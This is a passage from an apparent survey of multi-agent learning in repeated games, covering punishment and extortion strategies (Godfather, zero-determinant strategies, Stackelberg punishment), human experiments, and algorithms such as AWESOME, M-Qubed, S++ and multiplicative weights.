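Chicken is a partial exception, since Godfather averaged 2.849 even with Q0. Littman and Stone's preliminary explanation is that Q0 learns to cooperate for a while and then tries defecting, which yields a high payoff at first. Godfather's punishments then lower Q0's estimate of the value of defecting until it goes back to cooperating. The cycle repeats every few dozen rounds.

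Godfather with Q1 was the only pairing that settled on mutual cooperation in every game, including deadlock. A selfish leader would still prefer Bully in chicken, where it gets 3.37 instead of 2.95, at least if the other player isn't also a Bully. Littman and Stone point out that a player may gain by convincing a leader that the player can't recognise the effects of its own actions, because the leader then has no reason to threaten it.

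### The cost of punishing

In the assurance game, Bully and Godfather both lead Q1 to mutual cooperation, but the leader gets 2.850 with Bully and 2.805 with Godfather. Godfather gets less because it punishes defections that are only exploration. This punishment reduces the follower's payoff more than the leader's, by about 0.145 per round.

Punishing deliberate defections also hurts the punisher. In Stone and Littman's auction example, bidder A is winning licence 37 for $1 million and competing with bidder B for licence 63. B threatens A by bidding $1.1 million for licence 37 and $13,000,037 for licence 63, where the last two digits refer to licence 37. If A gives up licence 37 instead of stopping its bids for licence 63, B may have to buy a licence it never wanted.

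Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, look for the punishment that costs the leader least. The leader sets a cap θ on the follower's payoff and solves

maximise V_L(π, BR(π)) subject to V_F(π, BR(π)) ≤ θ.

Here π is the leader's policy, BR(π) is the follower's best response to it, and V_L and V_F are the leader's and follower's expected payoffs. With no cap, the solution is the ordinary Stackelberg commitment. If the cap is set at the follower's security level, the solution is whichever of the harshest punishments gives the leader the highest payoff. A cap in between gives a milder punishment, which may be all the leader needs.

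Cooper and colleagues compute the solution for games in which players take turns and the possible moves form a tree. Their algorithm works backwards from the final positions and records the payoff pairs the leader can bring about from each position. Where the leader moves, it can choose any branch or randomise between branches. Where the follower moves, the leader can steer it to a branch by making the alternatives as unattractive as possible. At the start of the tree, the algorithm picks the pair within the cap that is best for the leader. The algorithm is efficient, but the problem becomes NP-hard if the players move simultaneously or chance affects the outcome.

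One test of the method is a driving problem. Two cars approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and the car that starts closer has the right of way. If a human driver enters the bridge without the right of way, a self-driving car that always avoids collisions has to back off, so the human can always go first. Each player in the simulated game earns 13 cents minus 1 cent for every two seconds before it gets across. The harshest punishment is to block the bridge indefinitely, which also leaves the self-driving car with nothing. If the human's earnings are capped at 2 cents, the Stackelberg punishment is to block the human for 18 seconds and then finish crossing.

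In the experiment, 55 people recruited online each played 20 rounds. For 18 of them, the self-driving car was always cautious. For the other 37, it normally obeyed the right of way, but if the player pushed in, it punished them in the next round. All 16 people who pushed in against the cautious car did it again, while 14 of the 31 who pushed in against the punishing car never repeated it (p = 0.0016).

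The punishing car also sounded its horn when the human pushed in and throughout the punishment. Cooper and colleagues found that people didn't understand the car's behaviour without the horn, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the punishment from that of the horn. People have the same difficulty as Q0 if they don't know what the punishment is for. 85% of people described the punishing car's behaviour as fair, which wasn't significantly lower than the 91% for the cautious car.

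### Reciprocity in larger games

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) extends tit-for-tat to video games, where cooperating or defecting takes a long sequence of moves instead of the single action it takes in a payoff table. The leader has to work out whether the follower has defected. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to estimate values and choose actions when there are too many states to list in a table.

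Their agent prepares by training two pairs of policies in self-play, meaning against copies of itself. In one training run, each copy receives only its own reward, which produces policies for defecting. In the other, each copy receives the sum of both players' rewards, which produces policies for cooperating. The agent then plays a single game with an unfamiliar partner:

1. Start with the cooperative policy.
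2. After each of the partner's moves, estimate how much the partner gains from it compared with the cooperative move. The gain is d = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_C), where s is the current state, a is the actual move, a_C is the cooperative move, and Q is the partner's expected total payoff if both players cooperate from then on.
3. Add d to a running total, and keep cooperating while the total is below a threshold.
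4. When the total passes the threshold, play the defecting policy for k steps and then return to cooperation. Choose k so that the partner loses more than α times what it gained, where α is greater than 1.

In the prisoner's dilemma with γ at 0.9, the partner gains 2 by defecting once and loses 2 in each step of mutual defection, compared with mutual cooperation. If α is 1.5, the loss from punishment must exceed 1.5 × 2 = 3. One step of punishment gives a loss of only 2, while two steps give 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, so k is 2.

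Because the leader measures defection by its value, it doesn't punish a partner for taking a different but equally cooperative route, as a rule that compared actions would. The threshold also prevents small errors in the neural networks from triggering punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in a grid game called Coins and in a modified Atari game played from screen images, and they report that measuring defection by value was important to its success. They also note that cooperation is impossible in these games if both players see only the current screen, because it doesn't show how the other player behaved before. The leader uses its running total to keep track of that behavior.

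Under certain conditions, a fixed strategy can provably make cooperation the partner's best response whenever the agent is cooperating. The main condition is that the partner would lose more from missing out on future cooperation than it could gain from one defection. But the proof assumes that the partner knows everything about the game and the agent's strategy, and a naive learner has little chance of discovering this by trial and error in a single game.

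The agent aims for the largest combined payoff. This is reasonable in the symmetric games studied, but in other games it can divide the payoff unevenly between the players. A designer can train the cooperative policy on a different objective and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

### Fixing the ratio of the gains

Godfather enforces one outcome. A leader can also enforce a relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the follower does. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered these zero-determinant strategies, whose name comes from the matrix algebra in their proof. The strategies enforce an equation of the form

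a·s_L + b·s_F + c = 0,

where s_L is the leader's average payoff, s_F is the follower's, and the leader chooses a, b and c within limits set by the game. An extortionate strategy enforces

s_L − P = χ(s_F − P),

where P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ is greater than 1. With P = 1 and χ = 3, the leader's gain over mutual defection is always three times the follower's.

The leader needs to remember only the last round. It calculates that round's imbalance, which is its own gain minus three times the follower's gain, and divides it by 13. It then adds the result to 1 if it just cooperated, or to 0 if it just defected, to get its probability of cooperating next.

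| Last round (leader, follower) | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Imbalance | Probability that the leader cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 9/13 |
| Cooperated, defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | 0 |
| Defected, cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/13 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number 13 keeps every result between 0 and 1, and any larger number would also work. The method works because the leader's expected cooperation changes each round by one thirteenth of the expected imbalance. These changes add up to the difference between the leader's final and initial probability of cooperating, which can't be more than 1. The average imbalance therefore approaches zero over a long game, and the leader's average gain approaches three times the follower's.

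The two payoffs rise together, so the follower can only increase its own payoff by also increasing the leader's. Its best response is to cooperate in every round. The leader then switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 4/13 and back with probability 7/13, so it cooperates in 7/11 of rounds. The leader averages 41/11, or about 3.73, and the follower 21/11, or about 1.91, as in Press and Dyson's example.

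This outcome is still mutually beneficial in the basic sense, because the follower gets more than its security level of 1. But the follower receives only a quarter of the combined gain and would get 3 under Godfather. As χ grows, the leader's payoff approaches 4⅓ and the follower's approaches 1, the same limits as for a leader that commits to a schedule.

Setting χ to 1 instead gives both players equal payoffs, which tit-for-tat achieves over an infinitely long game. A generous strategy replaces P with the payoff for mutual cooperation, here 3. With χ = 3, the leader's payoff then falls short of 3 by three times as much as the follower's, and the follower's best response gives both players 3. Another choice of the constants gives an equalizer, which fixes the follower's average payoff at a chosen value whatever the follower does, so the follower has no reason to cooperate.

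### Memory and patience

Press and Dyson's strategies use only the previous round and assume that players care about their long-run average payoffs. Researchers later built versions with longer memories, such as those in *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (2021), but it was unclear whether the extra memory gave the leader more control. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, prove that it does not. If any strategy, however complex, can enforce a relation between expected payoffs, so can a strategy that uses only the follower's last action and the probabilities with which the leader chose its own last action. A linear program can determine whether a relation is enforceable and, if it is, construct the strategy.

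This result is about what a leader can force on an arbitrary opponent. The follower may still need memory, because a learner like Q0 can't connect the leader's defections with its own.

Dimou and McAvoy also calculate how much the future must matter. For the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, their formula for the lowest discount factor at which a leader can enforce a relation with χ > 1 simplifies to

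γ_min = 1 − 2(χ − 1)/(4χ + 1).

If γ is the probability that the game continues after each round, the threshold also gives the expected length of the shortest suitable game.

| χ | Lowest discount factor | Expected number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.857 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.692 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 0.561 | 2.3 |

More extreme ratios are easier to enforce. As χ approaches 1, the threshold also approaches 1, and Dimou and McAvoy prove that no strategy can enforce exactly equal payoffs in the discounted game. Tit-for-tat, for example, can't prevent a follower from defecting first and keeping a small advantage. It can still make cooperation the follower's best response when γ ≥ 2/3, so this limit isn't an argument for extortion. A leader that can enforce an extortionate strategy can also enforce a generous one with the same χ, because the thresholds are the same.

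### People against extortionate programs

In theory, a follower that cares only about its own payoff accepts extortion. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested whether people do. Sixty biology students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. Each point in the standard game was worth 10 euro cents, so mutual cooperation paid each player 30 cents a round and mutual defection paid 10. One of the programs, strong extortion, used the probabilities worked out above for a factor of 3.

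| Program | Factor χ | Program's and person's predicted payoffs if the person always cooperates | Program's actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 3 | 37.3 and 19.1 cents | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion | 1.5 | 33.1 and 25.4 cents | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 1.5 | 30 and 30 cents | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 3 | 30 and 30 cents | 23.7 cents |

Both extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as the theory guarantees. But they earned less than the generous programs because people cooperated with them in only 34.2% of rounds, compared with 67.7% for the generous programs. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With the extortionate programs, it rose only from 30.3% to 39.7%, which could have been due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortion never cooperated.

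Refusing to cooperate with the strong extortioner cost the students money. Cooperating 10 percentage points less often lowered a student's earnings by 1.1 cents per round and the program's by 2.9 cents. The students' total earnings imply an average of about 12.8 cents per round against strong extortion and 28 cents against strong generosity. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusals as costly punishment, motivated at least partly by a wish for fairness. More than half of the participants said that equality had affected their decisions.

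Fairness may not be the whole explanation. The extortionate programs open with a defection and never cooperate after mutual defection, whereas the generous ones open with cooperation and sometimes offer it again after mutual defection. A person who played tit-for-tat would eventually get stuck in mutual defection with an extortionate program, even with no wish to punish it. The students did reciprocate, cooperating 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise.

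*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) reports the opposite result from experiments in which the game was long enough for people to learn and they knew they were playing a computer. Once they had learned, people cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs finished with an average payoff above that of mutual cooperation. The results may differ because people needed more time to learn, or because they resented a computer less than a human opponent. A naive learner has no sense of fairness, so these later results are probably the better guide to how it would respond, provided it has enough memory.

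When people do the extorting, their success depends on whether the other player has a good alternative. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort one another but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), some players had more power than their partners. Those who used it to extort averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who did not. The extorters' partners averaged 16.1 cents, when they would have received 22.1 from a player who did not extort.

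How well a fixed strategy works depends on how well the leader has guessed what kind of opponent it faces. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran thousands of computer tournaments with 195 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that no single strategy did well in all the settings.

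## Deciding whether to follow or to lead

Bully and Godfather keep trying to lead even when the other player can't be led. In chicken, two Bullies get 1 each, although either would get 1.5 by giving way. An agent that always gives way, however, lets its opponent choose the outcome. An agent facing an unfamiliar opponent has to infer from that opponent's moves whether to lead or follow, and its own moves affect the moves it observes.

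### Three criteria

*New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Powers and Shoham, 2004) sets out what an agent in this position should achieve. The agent knows the payoff table and sees every action. Its designer chooses a class of opponents it should play especially well against. After a learning period, its average payoff must meet three criteria with high probability, each within a small tolerance ε.

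- **Targeted optimality:** Against any opponent in the chosen class, the agent earns what a best response would earn.
- **Compatibility:** Against a copy of itself, it earns at least what it would get in its worst undominated equilibrium. An equilibrium is undominated if no other equilibrium pays one player more without paying the other less.
- **Safety:** Against any opponent at all, it earns its security level.

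Powers and Shoham object to two older standards for learning agents. The first requires a learner to settle on a fixed policy, which they say restricts how the agent plays instead of what it earns. In their version of chicken, two players who take turns defecting average 2.5 each, while two who always cooperate get 2. The second standard, no regret, requires an agent to do at least as well as the best single action would have done against the moves its opponent actually made. Against tit-for-tat, an agent can meet this standard only by defecting in every round, even though cooperating pays more.

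Their own compatibility criterion is weaker than it looks. Applied to the three stage games, it requires the following.

| Game | Security level | Payoff that compatibility requires | Payoff from mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Chicken | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Assurance | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Only in assurance do two copies have to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, they can meet all three criteria by defecting forever.

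### Bullying first and testing afterwards

Powers and Shoham also built an algorithm that meets the criteria against stationary opponents, which choose their actions with the same probabilities in every round. It combines a version of Bully that can commit to mixtures of actions, a best response to past play, and the defensive strategy that guarantees the security level.

1. Play Bully for a fixed number of rounds.
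2. For a second period, keep bullying as long as it pays what it would against a follower. If the recent average falls short, switch with some probability to a best response to the opponent's play so far.
3. Compare how often the opponent used each action in the opening rounds and in the latest rounds. If the frequencies are nearly the same, treat the opponent as stationary and settle on a best response.
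4. If they differ and bullying is paying off, continue to bully. If it isn't, best respond to the opponent's recent play in each round.
5. For the rest of the game, switch to the defensive strategy for a while whenever the average payoff falls below the security level.

The random switch in the second step helps when two copies meet in chicken. Both start by defecting and get 1 each. If one gives way first, the other finds that bullying now works and keeps doing it. The learning period in the proof is proportional to (b/ε)³/δ, where b is the largest difference between payoffs, ε is the tolerance and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Halving ε therefore makes the period eight times as long.

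The test in the third step can wrongly classify an opponent that would cooperate as stationary. In the prisoner's dilemma, the algorithm opens by defecting. Tit-for-tat cooperates once and then defects for as long as the algorithm does. Since tit-for-tat's action frequencies hardly change, the algorithm treats it as stationary, best responds to constant defection, and gets 1 per round, although mutual cooperation would have earned it 3.

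To avoid this mistake, an agent has to vary its own behaviour and compare what the opponent does after each of its actions. The students in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment cooperated 81.1% of the time after their opponent cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. Against a player who reciprocates like this, steady cooperation earns 2.43 per round and steady defection earns 1.88. An agent that looked only at how often the player cooperated overall would defect, because defection earns more against any fixed frequency of cooperation.

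### Opponents with a limited memory

Powers and Shoham's next algorithm, Manipulator (2005), extends the target class to opponents with bounded memory, whose choices depend only on the last few rounds. Tit-for-tat belongs to this class because it remembers one round. This class is difficult because the number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of rounds remembered. With two actions each, two players can produce 4 different histories in one round, 16 in two rounds and 1,024 in five, and the opponent may react differently to each.

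In Crandall and Goodrich's (2011) *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, Manipulator first computes the Nash bargaining solution and tries to enforce it for a certain number of rounds. If the opponent learns to play its part, Manipulator keeps playing that solution. If not, it switches to a rule that roughly best responds to past play, and if that earns less than the security level, it falls back on the defensive strategy.

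This opening is better for the follower than Bully's, because the Nash bargaining solution gives both players more than their security levels whenever both can gain.

### Retreating to an equilibrium

Conitzer and Sandholm take a more cautious approach in *AWESOME*, which stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium". The algorithm computes a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in advance and divides the repeated game into blocks of rounds called epochs.

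1. Assume that everyone is playing the equilibrium, and play the agent's own part of it. After each epoch, compare each player's action frequencies with the equilibrium probabilities.
2. If any frequency is too far off, drop this assumption and assume instead that the other players are stationary. Pick an action at random and repeat it, switching only when another action would have done significantly better against the last epoch's play.
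3. If a player's frequencies change too much from one epoch to the next, forget everything and return to the first step.

The thresholds have to change over time. Suppose an opponent chooses between two actions with equal probability, an epoch lasts 100 rounds, and the algorithm tolerates a deviation of less than 10 percentage points. The opponent would fail the test by chance in about 6% of epochs, so the algorithm would never stop restarting. With a fixed threshold, the algorithm also can't detect an opponent whose deviation stays just within it. AWESOME therefore tightens the thresholds while lengthening the epochs fast enough that it may never make another false rejection.

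Conitzer and Sandholm prove that, for any finite number of players and actions, AWESOME learns a best response to stationary opponents and converges to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game when every player uses it. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection, so two copies of AWESOME each get a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 they could get by cooperating.

AWESOME also fails to sustain cooperation with a better partner, such as Godfather, which is tit-for-tat in this game. AWESOME starts by defecting, and Godfather soon defects too, which looks like equilibrium play. If AWESOME did drop the equilibrium assumption and happened to try cooperating for an epoch, Godfather would cooperate as well. AWESOME would then calculate that defecting does better against a cooperator and switch back, because it evaluates each action against what the opponent has just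 done and ignores how the opponent would respond.

Conitzer and Sandholm acknowledge that repeated games have other equilibria, in which players react to each other's behaviour. They chose an equilibrium of the one-round game because it is simple, always exists and doesn't depend on how players value the future. A designer could use a folk theorem equilibrium instead, but the algorithm would then also need a test for conditional behaviour.

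### How long to keep leading

In *Sequential targeted optimality as a new criterion for teaching and following*, Knobbout and Vreeswijk (2011) recommend leading first and following if that fails. The agent gives up leading when its payoff stays too far below what it could have earned against a follower. They treat the permitted probability of failure, δ, as a measure of stubbornness, since a smaller δ means that the agent needs more evidence before it stops leading. They also require the agent's way of leading to work on its own way of following, because otherwise two copies of the agent might never coordinate.

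In an infinitely long game, a failed attempt to lead has no effect on the average payoff. In a finite game it can be expensive. Suppose an agent in chicken tries to bully for 1,000 rounds and meets another Bully. It loses 0.5 per round compared with giving way, or 500 in total. If it meets a memoryless Q-learner instead, Littman and Stone's averages suggest that bullying earns about 0.92 more per round than following would. Over 30,000 rounds, that is worth about 27,700, so the attempt pays off even if only one stranger in fifty is a follower. Over 2,000 rounds, more than a fifth of strangers would have to be followers. (These figures assume that the follower gives way at once. A slow learner makes the case for leading weaker.)

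The follower pays for this success, because it earns about 1 less per round than it would with another follower.

Some opponents can't be led because no threat or offer can influence them. Knobbout and Vreeswijk give the example of a game in which the opponent always gets 0, while the agent gets 1 only if the two actions match. The agent can secure 0.5 by choosing at random and then shift towards a best response if the opponent favours one action.

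### M-Qubed

The algorithms above need to know the opponent's payoffs. M-Qubed, which Crandall and Goodrich designed, knows only its own. They illustrate the difficulty with a player that has these payoffs:

| | Opponent plays c | Opponent plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays a | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Agent plays b | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Action a gives the agent a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. The agent should play a if the game is effectively zero-sum, with the opponent's payoff equal to 1 minus the agent's. It should also play a if both players have the same payoffs, and expect the opponent to choose d. But the table could equally describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which b is the cooperative action and the agent needs to play it to get 0.7 instead of 0.3. The agent can find out which game it is in only by taking the risk of playing b.

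M-Qubed balances three tendencies. It learns a best response by a method close to Q-learning. Its state consists of recent actions, so it can learn that defecting now makes the opponent defect later. It is cautious, and moves towards its defensive strategy when attempts to compromise fail. It is also optimistic, so it takes calculated risks for a higher payoff. An agent that was only cautious would settle for its security level, and one that was only optimistic would let a constant defector exploit it.

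Crandall and Goodrich prove that M-Qubed's long-run average is at least its security level. Against copies of itself, its average approaches the Nash bargaining solution in many two-player games. They summarise an agent's success by its level of compromise,

ℓ = (v − v_S + 1)/(v_N − v_S + 1),

where v is the agent's average payoff, v_S its security level and v_N its payoff under the Nash bargaining solution, all on a scale from 0 to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection scores 0.71 and mutual cooperation scores 1. But an extortionist averaging 3.73 would score about 1.10. A high score therefore tells the designer nothing about whether the other player has gained.

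### S++

S++ chooses among complete strategies, which Crandall calls experts. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) evaluates this choice by disappointment, the difference between what the best expert would have earned, given how the opponent would have responded to it, and what the agent actually earned. Regret ignores the opponent's response. Over 20 rounds of the standard prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation averages 3 per round and constant defection 1.2. Yet the cooperator has a regret of 2 per round and the defector has none, because regret is calculated as if tit-for-tat would have kept cooperating with a defector.

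Crandall shows that no algorithm can guarantee zero disappointment against an unknown opponent. For example, one opponent might cooperate forever if the agent's first move is to cooperate and defect forever otherwise, while another might do the reverse. Either first move would permanently lose the cooperation of one of them, and the agent has no evidence beforehand about which one it is facing.

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) explain how S++ builds its experts from the description of the game. S++ finds joint plans that maximise different weighted sums of the players' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, these plans give (3, 3), (5, 0) and (0, 5), and alternating between two of them gives further compromises such as (4, 1.5). S++ selects five plans and turns each into two experts. One plays its half of the plan on the assumption that the opponent will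 play the other half. The other also punishes deviations until the opponent has lost what it gained from them. The version that played against people had three more experts: the defensive strategy, another preventative strategy, and a reinforcement learner that can discover how to exploit a constant cooperator.

To choose among them, S++ keeps an aspiration level α, the average payoff that it currently considers achievable. It discards any expert whose highest possible payoff is below α, follows one of the rest for m rounds, and then updates:

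α ← λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R

Here R is its average payoff over those m rounds, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the aspiration changes.

Suppose α starts at 4 and λᵐ is 0.9. An expert that demands the (4, 1.5) compromise qualifies, but the opponent refuses and both get 1. The aspiration falls to 3.7, then 3.43, 3.19 and 2.97. The experts that offer mutual cooperation don't qualify until it reaches 2.97. If the opponent accepts, S++ gets 3 per round and its aspiration rises towards 3 without passing it, so it has no reason to break the arrangement.

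This process makes S++ both a leader and a follower. When two copies play the game of chicken, each first tries to bully the other and then switches to a fair expert. Against Bully, S++ learns to give way. It also learns to bully some reinforcement learners, so the other player's payoff depends partly on how well that player resists.

Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms across all 144 types of two-player game with two actions and strictly ranked outcomes. S++ ranked first or second on each of six measures at each of three game lengths. M-Qubed ranked 14th by average payoff in games of 100 rounds, 20th in games of 1,000 and 4th in games of 50,000, so its patient strategy helped only in very long games.

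### People and cheap talk

S++ did less well with people. In a first study, people played four games of at least 50 rounds against S++, against a reinforcement learner, or against one another. S++ and its human partners reached the mutually cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people had the same difficulty.

Crandall and colleagues then added cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. The resulting algorithm, S#, generates messages from its current expert. An expert that punishes deviations, for example, can send messages that propose a plan, threaten punishment, announce that punishment is under way and later declare forgiveness. If the other player proposes an acceptable plan, S# considers only experts that fit it. S# uses proposals less often from players who break their own, and it stops sending messages to players who repeatedly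 ignore its proposals.

Across three studies, 220 people played 472 games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and a game that rewards taking turns. They didn't know whether their partner was a person or S#. In some games, both players could choose messages from a fixed list before each round.

Without messages, people did not often cooperate with each other or with S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation for both kinds of pair. Two copies of S++ without messages cooperated about as often as two people with messages, and two copies of S# with messages cooperated even more often. S# made more threats than people did and gave less praise, but the volunteers rated its messages as just as useful.

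Pairs of people cooperated less often than the machines because they sometimes defected after they had begun cooperating, which almost always left them with less money or fewer points, and because many broke promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had done neither, they would have cooperated almost as often as two copies of S#. This estimate assumes that the rest of their behaviour would have stayed the same, which may not be realistic.

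The doubling is good evidence that explaining a threat helps people respond to it. The car horn may have helped in the same way in Cooper and colleagues' driving experiment. The doubling is weaker evidence about how people treat a partner they know is a machine, because S#'s identity was hidden from the players. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes a "machine penalty" in earlier experiments. People expected a machine to be as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. The effect was clearest in single-round games without communication.

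Whether people cooperate with a machine also depends on how it behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with agents they knew were based on large language models. They cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other people, but less with agents that were selfish or always cooperated. Participants met a new partner in each of ten rounds, so the result concerns a machine's manner and reputation for fairness more than its ability to punish.

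### Designing a menu

S++ tries out different deals during the game. A learner can instead choose in advance which deals its opponent will be able to reach. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) calls this set the algorithm's menu. Each item on the menu gives the long-run frequency of every cell in the payoff table, which determines both players' average payoffs. The menu contains every set of frequencies that an opponent can produce against the algorithm, and all mixtures of them. A strategic opponent who knows the algorithm picks the item that gives it the highest average payoff.

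The menus of four simple algorithms in the prisoner's dilemma look like this, with the learner's payoff first.

| Learner's algorithm | Corners of the menu | Item that a selfish opponent picks |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | (3, 3), (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Always defect | (5, 0), (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Tit-for-tat | (3, 3), (1, 1), (2.5, 2.5) | (3, 3) |
| Cooperate until the opponent defects, then always defect | (3, 3), (5, 0), (1, 1) | (3, 3) |

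An opponent can repeat the same mixture of actions forever, so for every such mixture the learner's menu must contain the result of some mixture that the learner could play in reply. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that the learner can offer any closed set that meets this condition and includes all mixtures of its items. Tit-for-tat meets the condition by cooperating as often as its opponent does.

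Their proof also shows how to add an item to an existing menu. The opponent signals its choice through its early moves, and both players then follow a schedule that produces the chosen frequencies. If the opponent leaves the schedule, the learner returns to its original algorithm for the rest of the game. The last algorithm in the table has this structure, with constant defection as the fallback.

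Whether adding mutual cooperation to the menu helps the learner depends on the opponent's payoffs. It helps against an opponent with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, because the learner then gets 3 instead of 1. But an opponent with the payoffs of chicken would have cooperated even with a constant defector, giving the learner 5. Once the menu includes mutual cooperation, this opponent picks that instead, and the learner gets 3.

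Arunachaleswaran and colleagues call an algorithm Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm does at least as well against every possible opponent and better against some. They show that several popular no-regret algorithms are not Pareto-optimal in some games. Algorithms with no swap regret, a stronger property, are always Pareto-optimal. No swap regret means that the learner couldn't have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, the set of outcomes an opponent can bring about, and the menu of every no-regret algorithm includes it.

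They suggest starting from this menu and adding outcomes that could help the learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a no-regret learner cannot add any. Defecting would have given it a higher payoff in any round in which it cooperated, so its menu is the same as constant defection's. To offer mutual cooperation, the learner has to give up the no-regret guarantee. It can still keep its security level, because every item on the last menu in the table gives it a payoff of at least 1.

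A designer who has some idea of the opponent's payoffs can choose the menu more precisely. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) assumes that the learner knows the probability of each possible type of opponent, such as the eager and reluctant buyers in the pricing game. The paper gives an efficient method for finding the no-regret algorithm with the highest expected payoff. Without the no-regret requirement, its method is efficient only when the game or the number of types is small.

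The theory assumes an opponent that knows the algorithm and plans for the whole game. A naive learner does neither, so it may never find the menu item that would suit it best. The designer also decides how generous the menu is, since a selfish opponent would accept an extortionate schedule too.

### What to play against whom

The following table combines the tests and strategies above. It gives losses in payoff per round of the prisoner's dilemma unless it names another game.

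| Observed behaviour | Likely type | What to play | Cost of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses each action equally often whatever the agent does | Stationary player | A best response to those frequencies | 1 instead of 3 if the opponent is really playing tit-for-tat |
| Moves towards a best response to the agent's recent play | Follower | An offer with a threat if it remembers its own actions, or a constant action if it does not | In assurance, about 1.39 instead of 2.85 if the agent threatens a learner without memory |
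| Cooperates after the agent cooperates and defects after it defects | Leader making an offer | The agent's half of the deal, if it pays more than the security level | 3 instead of 5 if the opponent would have cooperated anyway |
| Repeats one action even when another would pay it more | Bully or slow learner | A limited attempt to lead, then a best response | In chicken, 1 instead of 1.5 while resisting a Bully, or 1.5 instead of 3 after giving way to a slow learner |
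| Proposes a plan and keeps to it | Partner that can coordinate | A strategy that fits the plan, with less trust after each broken promise | 0 instead of 1 in each round that the opponent breaks its promise to cooperate |
| Fits no pattern and keeps the agent below its security level | Unknown or hostile player | The defensive strategy | 1 instead of 3 if a deal was possible |

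## Steering a learner whose update rule is known

An agent that knows its opponent is a follower may also be able to find out how the opponent learns. Many programs use standard, published update rules, and a leader that knows the rule can predict the learner's response to any sequence of moves. Each of the leader's moves affects both its immediate payoff and what the learner does later, so accepting a lower payoff early can be worthwhile.

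In the usual version of this planning problem, the game lasts T rounds, and the leader knows T, both players' payoffs and the learner's update rule. The leader looks for the sequence of moves that maximizes its own total payoff. This objective does not include the learner's payoff, so whether the learner gains depends on the game and the learner's update rule.

### Multiplicative weights

Much of the theory concerns a rule called multiplicative weights, or Hedge. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) presents it as a softened version of always picking the action with the best record.

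1. Keep a score for each action, starting at zero.
2. Give each action the weight e^(η × score), where η is the learning rate, and choose each action with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, add to every action's score the payoff it would have earned against the leader's actual move. Do this even for the actions that the learner did not play.

Suppose η is 0.1 and the leader always cooperates in the assurance game. Each round, the learner would earn 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so the score for cooperating grows by 1 more than the score for defecting. The learner cooperates with probability 0.5 in the first round, 0.73 after 10 rounds and 0.95 after 30.

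The randomness protects the learner. If it always played the action with the highest score, an opponent could predict that action and make it yield nothing every time. Hartline shows that every deterministic rule has this weakness.

### Regret, swap regret and mean-based learning

External regret is the ordinary kind, measured against the best single action in hindsight:

regret = max over b of Σ u(aₜ, b) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

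Here aₜ and bₜ are the leader's and the learner's actions in round t, and u is the learner's payoff. A no-regret learner's average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds T grows. With k actions, payoffs between 0 and h, and a well-chosen learning rate, the expected regret of multiplicative weights is at most 2h√(ln k / T) per round.

Swap regret makes a finer comparison, in which each action can have its own replacement:

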